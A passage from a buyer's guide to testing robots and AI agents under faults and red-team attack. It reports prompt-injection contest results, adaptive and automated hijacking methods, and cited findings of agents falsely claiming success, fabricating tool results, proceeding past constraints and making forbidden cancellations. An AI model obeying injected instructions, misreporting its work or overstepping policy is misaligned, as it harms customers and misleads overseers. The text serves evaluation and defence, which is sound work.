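Long-term memory needs a separate test because a false note in memory can affect every later task, while MCP-Injector, ReliabilityBench and AgentCheck corrupt what a tool returns during a single task. The retailer could ask the vendor to store an old address for a test customer and then request a replacement parcel. The customer then gives the new address. A day later, in a fresh conversation, the tester requests another parcel and checks where the agent sends it. The vendor should restore the original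 memory before each trial so that a correction made in one trial does not carry over to the next.

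## Faults chosen by an attacker

An attacker watches what the system does, changes the input and tries again. Red-team testers do the same. Accidental faults, such as dirt on a lens, don't adapt to the system's response, so tests that use them can give sharply different results from red-team tests.

Suppose a sticker on the delivery robot's camera can sit in any of 100 positions. In 99 of them the robot still stops for pedestrians, and in one it always drives on. A buyer who tries 40 different positions at random has a 60% chance of seeing no failure. Even a buyer who tries all 100 will record a coverage of 99%. Someone who wants to cause a collision can try the positions one by one, find the bad one after about 50 attempts on average, and use it every time afterwards. The search is even shorter if the robot brakes slightly later as the sticker gets closer to the bad position.

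If position *i* occurs with probability p_i and the robot's coverage there is c_i, random testing estimates the average,

Σ p_i c_i,

while a patient attacker brings the robot to the minimum of the c_i. Here the average is 0.99 and the minimum is 0. The frequencies in the fault profile don't help, because the attacker decides how often each fault occurs. Automated worst-case searches also look for the minimum, but often with access to the software that an outsider lacks.

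### Altered signs and false positions

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues stuck black and white stickers on a real stop sign, having designed them to make one particular image classifier read it as a different sign. The classifier did so in all the images they took in a laboratory setting and in 84.8% of the video frames they took from a moving car. The team knew the classifier's internals and tested it alone, without the map or other sensors a vehicle might have, so the 84.8% doesn't measure how often a vehicle would crash. But few buyers would expect ordinary graffiti to have this effect so consistently.

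False navigation signals raise the same problem. The small, drifting position error that defeated Hickey and Vlahopoulos's simulated convoy might occur naturally only once a year on a delivery route, but an attacker with a transmitter could try to produce it at any time.

### Agents that read untrusted content

The best-studied attack on software agents is indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The retailer's refund agent is an obvious target because it reads messages from strangers all day.

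A fixed list of known attacks is a poor test of resistance. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an agent that ran on a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the tasks to develop new attacks for this model and tried them on others, where the best new attack succeeded in 81% of cases.

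*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 12 published defences using attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

Attackers also succeed more often when they can retry. When CAISI repeated five attacks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always succeed, so some of the attacks must have been much harder to carry out than others. A buyer should therefore ask for the results of each attack, especially since the average would count sending a harmless email the same as leaking a customer's files.

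In a public contest described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models. Attacks through third-party content succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct requests to the agent. For a selected set of attacks, the success rate approached 100% on most models within ten queries.

A later contest, run by the security company Gray Swan, tested only attacks through third-party content and also required the agent's final reply to hide what had happened. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

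| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | about 12,000 | about 19,600 |
| Share that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Attempts per success, on average | about 200 | about 12 |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |

These were the most and least resistant models. Even at a rate of 0.5%, attackers succeeded in about a third of the scenarios. Their success rate stayed roughly constant throughout the contest, so there was no sign that they were running out of ideas.

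Participants could try an attack privately before submitting it to the judges. Across all models, the success rate is 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions, so a vendor who quotes a success rate should say what it is a percentage of.

Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. A retailer comparing several agents could therefore collect attacks that worked on the toughest agent and try them on the rest. Testing the toughest agent with attacks collected from weaker ones would make it look safer than it is.

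The organisers asked vendors to switch off the filters that normally screen a model's inputs and outputs, so the contest tested models rather than finished products. Gray Swan has since moved closer to testing what buyers receive. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of the contest up to August 2026 and describes a newer one against production agents, including the software around the model. Prize money has also grown, from $40,000 in the 2025 contest to $300,000 in the relaunched arena described in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Few buyers can offer that much, but buyers can still use the public results to shortlist models before testing the complete product.

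### Designing a red-team exercise for a purchase

A red team needs a goal that somebody can check afterwards, such as "Obtain a refund on an order that the customer never placed", which can be checked in the payment system's records. If the goal is only "Try to break the agent", people may disagree about whether an odd reply counts. *GreyZone* (2026), a platform for attacking realistic agent applications, points out that a failed attack shows only that the testers did not verify one particular violation under the conditions they used, so the buyer should set several goals.

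The attacker's budget should limit whatever is scarce, which for people is usually working hours. For an automated attacker, it might limit the number of attempts or the money spent on computing, and specify the exact model that generates the attacks. The same budget should apply to each vendor's product.

The test also needs rules for the attackers' access. Nasr and colleagues distinguish between attackers who know everything about a model, those who see its numerical scores, and those who see only its final output. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, the attackers controlled one piece of content, but they could read the conversation leading up to it and knew which action they had to cause. Real attackers usually know less. For the refund agent, a sensible rule would let the red team write to it as customers and read its replies, but not see its instructions or logs. A second round could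 reveal the instructions, since a former employee might leak them.

An attacker's access includes feedback, which shows when an attempt is getting closer to success. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), the automated attackers received a score after each attempt, with partial credit if the target agent called the right tool with the wrong details. Such feedback speeds up the search, as does seeing the robot brake a little later as the sticker nears the bad position. A stranger writing to the refund agent would see only its reply, not a score.

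The team should record every attempt, including failures, with the input, the response, the time and the product version. The vendor must not change the product during the exercise, and the buyer should restore the test accounts and the agent's memory after each attempt. The team should also group similar successful attacks, because the vendor may be able to stop all of them by fixing one weakness. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that many successes may be one attack repeated. Even after Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates, 63 of their successful attacks were minor variations on one template.

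A useful measure is the effort to first success, the number of attempts or hours the team needs to reach each goal. The following results are invented and assume a budget of 200 attempts per goal.

| Goal | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Refund on an order that does not exist | 14 | 90 |
| Refund above the permitted limit | 60 | Not reached |
| Another customer's address | 8 | 35 |
| Email to an outside address | 150 | Not reached |
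| Cancellation of someone else's order | Not reached | 120 |

A goal that the team didn't reach counts as "more than 200", so the team can't calculate an average, but it can still find the median, which is 60 attempts for vendor A and 120 for vendor B. After each success, the team should repeat the attack several times, because agents respond differently from run to run and an attack that works only once is less alarming than one that works every time.

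A team that attacks vendor A first will bring what it learned to vendor B. Two teams working in opposite orders would reduce this bias. The buyer can also hide the vendors' names, as Gray Swan did with the models in its contest.

### What US defence guidance asks for

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational and live-fire testing of military systems that use AI. Live-fire testing, which examines how well a system survives attack and how effective it is as a weapon, must include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". Poisoning means tampering with the data used to train or test a model. Interrogation means querying the system for information, and evasion means deceiving it, for example with an altered stop sign. Extraction means drawing specific information out of data. Testers must also consider attacks on the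 data, the model and the sensors. A civilian buyer could arrange evasion tests on a finished robot, but would need the developer's cooperation to test resistance to poisoned training data.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains why such tests matter for autonomous systems. An enemy can block or falsify their data links, small changes to an input can deceive their machine-learning components, and there may be no human operator to notice a problem. The guidebook recommends simulated adversaries using varied attacks, tests of each layer of defence, and an assessment of how a successful attack would affect the mission. Testers should repeat the cycle as they learn more about the system, and red teams should continue attacking it after acceptance.

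It also acknowledges that the testers' assumptions about an enemy may be wrong and that repeated attacks wear out equipment. Its section on adversarial testing doesn't specify the attacker's budget, the number of attempts or a measure of success, so a buyer who copied it into a contract would have to add all three.

Much of this guidance does not cover the refund agent. The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) until test procedures for them mature. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) also leaves generative AI testing to later editions. For now, buyers of language-model agents will find more practical help in the public contests.

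### Does the result depend on the attacker?

A vendor whose product does badly may object that the result reflects the red team's skill and stamina as much as the product. Good evidence supports this objection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the team's make-up and instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools can all change the outcome significantly. In Gray Swan's contest, a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

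Automated attackers have widened the gap. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) reports that its attacking program hijacked Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the first try in 28.6% of cases, where human contestants had averaged 1.0%. The comparison somewhat favors the program, which used strategies it had already learned, while the human figure includes exploratory attempts. Still, Dziemian and colleagues describe their contest rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, and this result suggests that the bound depends on who is attacking. By autumn 2026, attacks from the contest worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models, yet Kurakin and colleagues could still hijack Gemini with a team of AI agents. Every model they tested became less resistant as the attacker became more capable.

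If the same attacker with the same budget tests every vendor's product, the results may at least allow a buyer to rank the products. Some evidence supports this. The order of the models stayed largely stable during Gray Swan's contest, and Claude Opus 4.5, the model that best resisted human attackers, was also the exception to the high success rates in *Agent Against Agent*. However, the goals and the judging must also be the same for every product. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates fail because of differences like these.

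A fixed budget of attempts can also favour the wrong product. One vendor's filter might stop all the common attacks but fail completely once someone finds a way round it, while another's lets a few attacks through from the start but never gets much worse. The first filter would look better after 50 attempts but worse after 5,000. Reporting results at several points, such as 10, 100 and 200 attempts, may reveal this reversal, but only if it happens within the budget.

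Nasr and colleagues object to artificial limits on the attacker's computing power because they want to know whether a defence works, not how long it holds. They would not call a defence secure if it fell to a cluster of processors running for a day. They are right about claims of security, but a retailer choosing between two agents has the narrower question of which is harder to break, and a test with a limited budget answers that reasonably well. The retailer should still compare the effort of an attack with its reward. If an attack takes 120 automated attempts at a few pence each and yields a £500 refund, the agent is worth attacking even if it is harder to break than its competitor.

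The buyer should also find out whether the red team is any good. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that a clean result is informative only if the team would break weak products more often than strong ones. Let q₁ be its chance of breaking a weak product and q₀ its chance of breaking a strong one. A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the product is weak by

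(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

Suppose the retailer initially thinks an agent is as likely to be weak as strong. If the team would break 90% of weak products and 10% of strong ones, a clean result cuts the probability of weakness from 50% to 10%. If it would break only 5% of weak products and 1% of strong ones, the probability falls only to 49%.

Nobody knows these rates exactly, but the retailer can roughly estimate them by asking a vendor for a copy of its agent with one important safeguard switched off, then giving that copy to the red team without telling them about the change. If the team can't break the copy within the budget, their failure to break the real product is very weak evidence that it is secure.

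## Deciding what counts as a pass

The buyer and vendor should agree before the trial which responses to each fault will count as a pass. When tape covers a robot's camera, for example, a buyer might accept a stop, a slower journey or a call for help. Accidental faults rarely have a criterion as clear as the one available to a red team trying to obtain an undeserved refund, which can check the payment records to see whether it succeeded.

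### Acceptable responses

| Response | Products it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on unaffected | Those with a backup, or with no safe way to stop | A second computer takes over a car's steering |
| Continue in a degraded mode | Those that can work more slowly or do less | A delivery robot slows to walking pace and uses only its laser scanner |
| Hand over to a person | Those with somebody available in time | A refund agent passes the request to a clerk |
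| Stop safely | Those that create no new danger by stopping | A warehouse robot halts in an empty aisle |

Stopping can be dangerous, even though it often looks like the cautious choice. A drone that switches off its motors will crash. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, an article written by a vendor, warns that cutting the power to a humanoid robot makes it fall, which may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. A draft safety standard for self-balancing industrial robots from ISO, the international standards body, is still at the committee stage.

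A vehicle can do harm even if it stops without hitting anything. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. According to SFCTA, the local transportation authority, more than 1,500 of Waymo's driverless taxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. At least three of them obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

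One taxi tested at one dark traffic light would probably have passed. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them on the day of the outage, according to a company statement quoted in Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. But the vehicles sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many asked at once that a backlog built up. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo announced an update that gives the vehicles more information about regional outages. A buyer of 100 delivery robots should have several of them call for help at the same time and measure how long each waits for an answer.

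The contract also needs to define a safe stop, which the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Smith wants the definition to include a minimum standard that rules out pausing in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not. An article from Stanford CIS (2022) suggests ranking stopping places, from an active lane through narrow and wide shoulders to a parking lot. Regulation may not settle the matter. A UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Two months earlier, the engineering body SAE had pointed out that the draft did not require manufacturers to report a stop in an unsafe place, in a proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). For a delivery robot, the buyer could rank the edge of the pavement first, the middle second and the road last, and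 fail any stop in the road.

### Measuring each stage

A response has four stages: detection, diagnosis, reaction and recovery. Measuring them separately helps the vendor find the cause of a failure.

| Stage | Delivery robot with a covered camera | Refund agent that receives no payment confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Time until the camera alarm | Whether it notes the missing reply |
| Diagnosis | Whether the alarm identifies the right camera | Whether it checks if the payment went through |
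| Reaction | Time and distance until the robot slows or stops | Whether it avoids paying twice |
| Recovery | Time until normal service after someone removes the tape | Whether the customer ends up with exactly one refund |

In *Qualitative Evaluation of Fault Hypotheses with Non-Intrusive Fault Injection* (2015), Frtunikj, Fröhlich and colleagues set separate time limits for detection and takeover in a test of RACE, a computer platform for electric cars. If the computer in charge of steering fails, the backup has to detect the failure within 10 milliseconds and take over within another 10. With a single limit of 20 milliseconds, a backup that took 15 to detect the failure and 5 to take over would pass, although its detection was too slow. The test also checks that the two computers are never in charge at the same time.

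Success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents know when not to act, found a pattern it calls "half-proceed", in which agents acknowledge a constraint and then carry on regardless. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, models with an extra reasoning phase noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The two groups recovered about equally often, so a buyer who looked only at recovery would have missed both differences.

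### How fast is fast enough?

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when its camera fails. It knows that the next 50 metres of road are clear, but nothing about the road beyond. If it detects the fault after *t* seconds and then brakes at *a* = 6 m/s² from speed *v*, its stopping distance is

d = v·t + v² / (2a).

Braking alone takes 400 / 12 = 33 metres. A car that detects the fault in 0.5 seconds travels 10 metres before braking, so it needs 43 metres. If detection takes 1.5 seconds, the car needs 63 metres. Only the first car stops within the 50 metres known to be clear. The second would hit an obstacle at the end of that stretch at about 46 km/h.

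The longest acceptable delay is (50 − 33.3) / 20 = 0.83 seconds, so the buyer should ask for the coverage at 0.83 seconds. This calculation assumes that the car brakes as soon as it detects the fault. If diagnosing the fault and engaging the brakes take a total of 0.3 seconds, about half a second remains for detection.

The car with the longer delay could still pass at a lower speed. At 17 m/s (61 km/h) it stops within 50 metres even with a delay of 1.5 seconds, so the buyer might accept it with a speed limit. If the cars braked at only 4 m/s², neither could stop in time from 20 m/s, because braking alone would take the whole 50 metres and leave no time for detection.

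### The oracle problem

In the braking example, testers can check whether the car passed with a tape measure. For many other responses, it is much harder to say what the correct behaviour would have been, which software testers call the oracle problem. Comparing the trial with a fault-free run doesn't solve it, because a robot with a covered camera probably should behave differently. If the robot takes a longer route at half the speed, that may be a sensible precaution or a sign that it is lost.

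Vendors often cannot say what counts as a pass either. In *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems* (2021), Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues drew on ten years of tests of more than 25 robotic and other autonomous systems at NREC and found that most of the systems had no testable safety specification in their design documents.

The team therefore wrote its own invariants, which are conditions that must hold throughout a run. Some came from the documentation, such as limits on speed and on the angles of a robot arm's joints. Others came from observing the system in normal use. To check timing, for example, the testers recorded a normal run, found the longest gap between two messages of the same type, and counted any gap more than three times that long as a violation. If a delivery robot normally reports its position at least every 0.8 seconds, it would fail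 the test by going more than 2.4 seconds without a report during a fault. Violations of such estimated limits led the team to potential infinite loops in one ground vehicle's software.

Checking invariants found many bugs that watching for software crashes would have missed. These made up 22 of the 27 bugs in the one proprietary system that came with a concrete safety specification, and 4 of the 12 in Fetch, an open-source warehouse robot which had no such specification. Even a simple invariant needs careful wording. The drone software ArduPilot kept the drone's speed within the limit in each of two directions but exceeded it overall. For example, a drone moving at 4 m/s north and 4 m/s east is travelling at 5.7 m/s, which is over a 5 m/s limit.

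Invariants derived from normal runs describe what a machine usually does, which may differ from what it should do. If a robot usually passes 20 centimetres from pedestrians, a limit derived from its recordings will allow 20 centimetres. A buyer can use recordings to set limits on things like message timing, but should set the limits that protect people independently of the recordings.

### Checking what an agent did

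To decide whether a software agent passes, testers usually compare the final state of the database with the correct one, or have a language model judge the record of the run. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, applied both methods to 2,160 simulated conversations with airline and retail customers. The language model gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it scored a conversation twice, but it agreed with the database check in only 56.2% of cases.

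In one conversation, a customer asked an airline agent to cancel a reservation that the airline's policy did not allow it to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway and ended the conversation politely, and the judge passed it. Human reviewers examined 120 conversations and confirmed 11 forbidden changes like this one. The judge passed at least 10 of the 11, even when given the policy document. A stronger model passed six without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations that the agent had handled correctly.

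A simple rule did better, catching all 11 of these cases. It checked that the database had changed if the task required a change and had stayed the same if it didn't. The rule does not check whether the agent made the right change, so it would pass an agent that refunded the wrong order.

Confident language seems to be part of why judges miss failures. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested five judges on agents that falsely claimed to have finished a task. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. A simple program that counted words and phrases scored 0.83 on new tasks. Judges can also distort a comparison between vendors. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found that judges accepted failures more often when the agent was more capable.

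Other evidence favours judges. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 agreed with human reviewers on 96% of 941 decisions about an agent's work. It scored specific rubric items instead of giving one overall verdict, and it is newer than the models Advani tested, so either difference might explain the better result.

An agent can pass a final-state check even if it broke the rules to reach the right result. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) scored retail agents on the result alone and then on both result and procedure. One agent's success rate fell from 68% to 16% and another's from 61% to 27%, which reversed their ranking. A language model did much of the procedural scoring, but humans checked 150 of its assessments and confirmed 89.3% of them.

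A buyer can tell whether a system has passed more easily than a company monitoring a live service can, because the buyer writes the test tasks and can specify the correct final state of each in advance. For the refund agent, the retailer should check the payment records first, then search the log for forbidden actions. A language model can help assess the tone and clarity of the replies, and a person should check a sample of its verdicts.

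### Silent failures and honest stops

If the refund agent reports that it cannot reach the payment system, a clerk can take over. If it tells the customer that the refund is on its way when it isn't, nobody knows there is anything to fix. A scoring system that counts both as "task not completed" gives the vendor no reason to prefer the honest response.

False claims of success made up 45% of airline failures and 47% of retail failures in the conversations that Advani studied, but only 3% of failures in technical support for phones, where the simulated customer could check the result. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that agents invented results in up to 38% of cases when a tool returned partial data, but mostly reported the failure when the tool refused outright.

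The extra penalty for a silent failure should reflect its cost to the buyer. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* tested SilentGuard, a program that checks tool results and can make the agent withhold an answer. With faults in a quarter of cases, the guarded agent answered 67% of tasks, and 3.3% of those answers were wrong. Without the guard, 24.6% of answers were wrong. If the unguarded agent answered every task, it would give about 25 wrong answers per 100 tasks, while the guarded agent would give about 2 and leave 33 tasks unanswered. The guard is therefore worthwhile if a wrong answer costs more than about 1.5 times as much as no answer. For a retailer, the ratio is probably much higher, since a clerk can deal with an unanswered request in minutes.

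A vendor whose agent fails this test may be able to fix it easily. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents stated a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. Adding one sentence that told the agent how to report a failed tool cut this rate to roughly a tenth.

### Products that stop too often

Rewarding systems for stopping when there is a fault tempts vendors to build ones that stop too readily. In the invented results that follow, each delivery robot makes 40 trips with a fault and 40 without one.

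| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| With a fault: stayed at least a metre from the dummy | 40 | 38 |
| With a fault: delivered the parcel | 0 | 27 |
| Without a fault: stopped needlessly | 34 | 2 |
| Without a fault: delivered the parcel | 6 | 38 |

A delivery robot that halts at every disturbance, including shadows and blowing leaves, can get a perfect safety score and still be useless. The buyer can detect this only by also scoring false alarms and deliveries on fault-free trips, and by mixing those trips with the fault-injected ones so that the vendor doesn't know which are which.

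Even a low rate of false alarms can cause many needless stops, because most trips involve no fault. If a robot stops needlessly on 5% of its trips, as robot B did, and makes 3,000 trips in 1,000 hours, it will make about 150 needless stops. The invented fault profile for this robot has 100 real faults in the same period.

False alarms also affect how a buyer should read a detection rate. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, agents reported a problem in 58.8% of trials where a tool returned a plausible wrong value, but also in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked correctly. The first figure alone therefore overstates their ability to recognise bad data. Safeguards can cause false alarms as well. Im found that checks meant to block forbidden changes did not significantly reduce the number of such changes. In the runs Im traced, the checks also rejected valid requests because the summaries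 they worked from left out details such as the order's status.

US car regulation already tests for both kinds of mistake. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires the automatic brakes on vehicles built from September 2029 to prevent collisions in the prescribed tests, but not to brake sharply for a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks. The system must also detect an obstructed sensor and warn the driver. However, the braking tests use clean sensors in dry weather and avoid low sun, so a vehicle can pass without anyone testing how it brakes with a dirty sensor.

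### Absolute and relative scores

A vendor can report how often its product succeeds under faults, or what share of its fault-free performance it retains. In ReliabilityBench, for example, the success rate fell from 96.9% to 84.0%, a retention of 87%. The two measures can rank products in opposite orders, as results from *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* show. That study counted a run as successful if it ended in the same state as a separate fault-free run by the same model.

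| Model | Success without a fault | Success with a fault | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 81% |
| Qwen3, reasoning version | 41.7% | 44.2% | 106% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.7% | 42.1% | 101% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.7% | 38.9% | 93% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly has the highest success rate with a fault, but it retains the smallest share of its fault-free success rate. The retained shares are rough, because two models exceed 100% even though faults are unlikely to have helped them, and the rates with and without faults come from slightly different sets of trials. The success rates also measure consistency more than competence, since a model that made the same mistake twice would count as successful. Claude Haiku 4.5 drops from first to last because the other three models often ended in different states even without a fault, so a fault had less consistency to disrupt.

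For a purchase, the absolute scores matter more, because customers receive parcels and not percentages of a robot's usual performance. If a share *f* of trips involves a fault, and the robot succeeds on a share S₀ of trips without a fault and S₁ of trips with one, its overall success rate is

(1 − f) · S₀ + f · S₁.

Suppose vendor A's robot succeeds on 95% of trips without a fault and 76% with one, while vendor B's succeeds on 85% and 80%. Vendor B's robot has the higher success rate under faults and keeps more of its fault-free success rate (94% against 80%), but if 10% of trips involve a fault, it delivers 84.5% of parcels and vendor A's delivers 93.1%. Vendor B's robot delivers more only if faults affect over 71% of trips. The buyer might still choose vendor B's robot if vendor A's failures under faults are dangerous and vendor B's only make parcels late.

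The retained share is a useful measure of how much a fault disrupts a product, especially when the vendor expects to improve the product's ordinary performance later. It is a poor contract target because a vendor can raise it by making the product perform worse when there is no fault.

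## How many trials support which claim

If a buyer blocks the front camera of a delivery robot 20 times and the robot responds acceptably every time, the estimated fault coverage is 100%. But a robot that mishandles one blocked camera in ten would still have a 12% chance of passing all 20 trials. Before relying on a result with no failures, the buyer should work out the highest failure rate that could plausibly produce it.

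### The zero-failure bound

Let *c* be the robot's coverage, its chance of handling the fault acceptably. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* passes in a row is cⁿ. A buyer who wants 95% confidence rules out every value of *c* that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The lowest value left satisfies cⁿ = 0.05, so the probability of mishandling the fault is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n.

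| Passes without a failure | Faults mishandled, at most | Coverage, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 74.1% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 86.1% |
| 59 | 5% | 95% |
| 299 | 1% | 99% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

At 95% confidence, it takes 59 passes with no failures to support a claim of "at least 95% coverage" and 299 to support "at least 99%". The 95% confidence means that a robot with coverage of 95% or less would pass all 59 trials at most about one time in 20. It doesn't mean that this particular robot has a 95% chance of being good enough, which also depends on how likely that was before the trials.

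The buyer and vendor should agree on the formula for the lower confidence bound, because published bounds differ. For 20 successes in 20 trials, the one-sided 95% lower bound is 86.1%. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives 83.2% because it uses a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the lower end.

Few robot tests include enough trials to support strong claims. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock et al., 2025) reports that tests usually run 10 to 60 trials per setting, because somebody has to reset the scene each time. A team at the Toyota Research Institute runs 50 per task and condition, according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026). Fifty trials without a failure support a claim of 94% coverage.

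Even a few failures substantially lower the coverage that a test can support. A robot that passes 36 of 40 trials has an estimated coverage of 90%, but the result supports only a claim of at least 79%.

### From coverage to a fleet

Suppose a robot's camera gets blocked once per 1,000 hours, and the robot has passed 59 trials. The buyer knows only that coverage exceeds 95%, so the robot may mishandle up to one blockage in 20, or one per 20,000 hours. At that rate, one robot working 3,000 hours a year would average more than six years between mishandled blockages. But a fleet running 2 million hours a year would have 2,000 blockages and could mishandle 100 of them.

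With 299 passes, the figure falls to 20 a year. To support a claim of no more than one a year, the robot would have to pass about 5,990 trials. At ten minutes per trial, 59 trials take ten hours, 299 take 50 hours and 5,990 take about 1,000 hours.

The 100 events are an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. Not every event would be an accident, because the trial always puts a dummy in the robot's way. On the street, a pedestrian may be in front of the robot only one time in 50, in which case 100 events would mean two collisions a year.

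### Trials that repeat each other

The formula treats every trial as separate evidence. But if the buyer runs 60 trials at the same kerb, in the same light and with the same dummy, most of them repeat the first result. If the buyer instead runs ten trials in each of six scenes, and all the trials in a scene end the same way, there are only six independent results. The robot could then be mishandling up to 39% of blockages, rather than up to 5%.

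Real trials usually fall between these extremes. Statisticians often approximate the effective number of trials as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where *m* is the number of trials per scene and ρ is the correlation between results from the same scene. If ρ is 0.3, the 60 trials are worth about 16, and the bound is 17%. Nobody can estimate ρ from a run without failures, so the buyer does better to use 60 different scenes.

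*Physical AI* points out that shared operators and continuous running can also make trials dependent on one another. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) give the example of a driverless car that makes several mistakes in a row after a sudden change in driving conditions. An initial failure can also corrupt the software's internal state and make the next failure more likely. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), independence is a more reasonable assumption if the software and its surroundings effectively reset between trials. The buyer can restart the robot and move the dummy each time. But restarting hides problems that build up, so a few trials should cover the lens repeatedly without a restart.

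Salako and Zhao also calculated how much confidence is justified for a cautious assessor who doubts that the tests are independent. In some cases a clean record justified less confidence than a record with some failures, because a long run of passes is also what an assessor would see if each trial merely repeated the one before. A few scattered failures are evidence against that. However, Salako and Zhao found that each additional failure greatly increases the testing needed to support the same claim.

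### Faults and situations as they occur in service

Even a very large number of trials can give the wrong answer if the conditions differ from those in service. In *Considering Workload Input Variations in Error Coverage Estimation*, Folkesson and Karlsson flipped random bits in a space-grade microprocessor while it sorted seven numbers. They tried 25 starting orders, with 4,000 injections for each. With one order, 7.80% of the faults led to wrong results that the processor didn't detect, compared with 13.67% when the numbers started in reverse order.

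The margins of error were about one percentage point, so chance does not explain the gap. Different starting orders changed how often the processor ran some parts of the program and which data it used. The processor caught errors in some kinds of data more readily than in others. A buyer who tapes over the camera only in empty aisles could likewise get a precise but misleading figure for a busy warehouse.

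Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, show that if the mix of faults or situations changes, coverage can in principle take any value from 0 to 1. They consider the extremes unlikely, but object to applying a measured coverage to a new setting without an argument that it still holds. They give the example of a computer tested under stronger radiation than it will meet in use, but of the same kind and from the same directions. Such an argument is sound there because the faults come faster but are otherwise the same, unless a second fault arrives before the computer has dealt with the first. By the same reasoning, taping a camera lens every ten minutes is a fair way to speed up the test if tape affects the camera as dirt does and the robot recovers fully between tapings.

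The product also has to stay the same throughout the trials. If the vendor repairs the software after trial 40, the count should restart at zero. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that a repair can introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and that only a long run without failures gives much assurance that it hasn't. An update after purchase raises the same problem.

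### Combining different faults

A buyer who has tested several faults can combine the results into one coverage figure,

c = Σ wᵢcᵢ,

where cᵢ is the coverage for fault *i* and wᵢ is that fault's share of all the faults that occur in service.

Overall coverage should weight each condition by its share of faults, but it is easy to weight by share of trips instead. Suppose a robot makes 900 trips by day and 100 by night. Its lens gets blocked on 1% of day trips and, because of condensation, on 9% of night trips. Coverage is 99% by day and 80% by night. Weighting by trips gives an overall coverage of 97.1%. But nine blockages happen by day and nine by night, so the two conditions should count equally, which gives 89.5%. The robot mishandles 1.9 blockages per 1,000 trips, while weighting by trips would give an estimate of 0.5. Popov and Strigini warn about this mistake and note that it can also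 underestimate coverage, so the result is not a safe bound.

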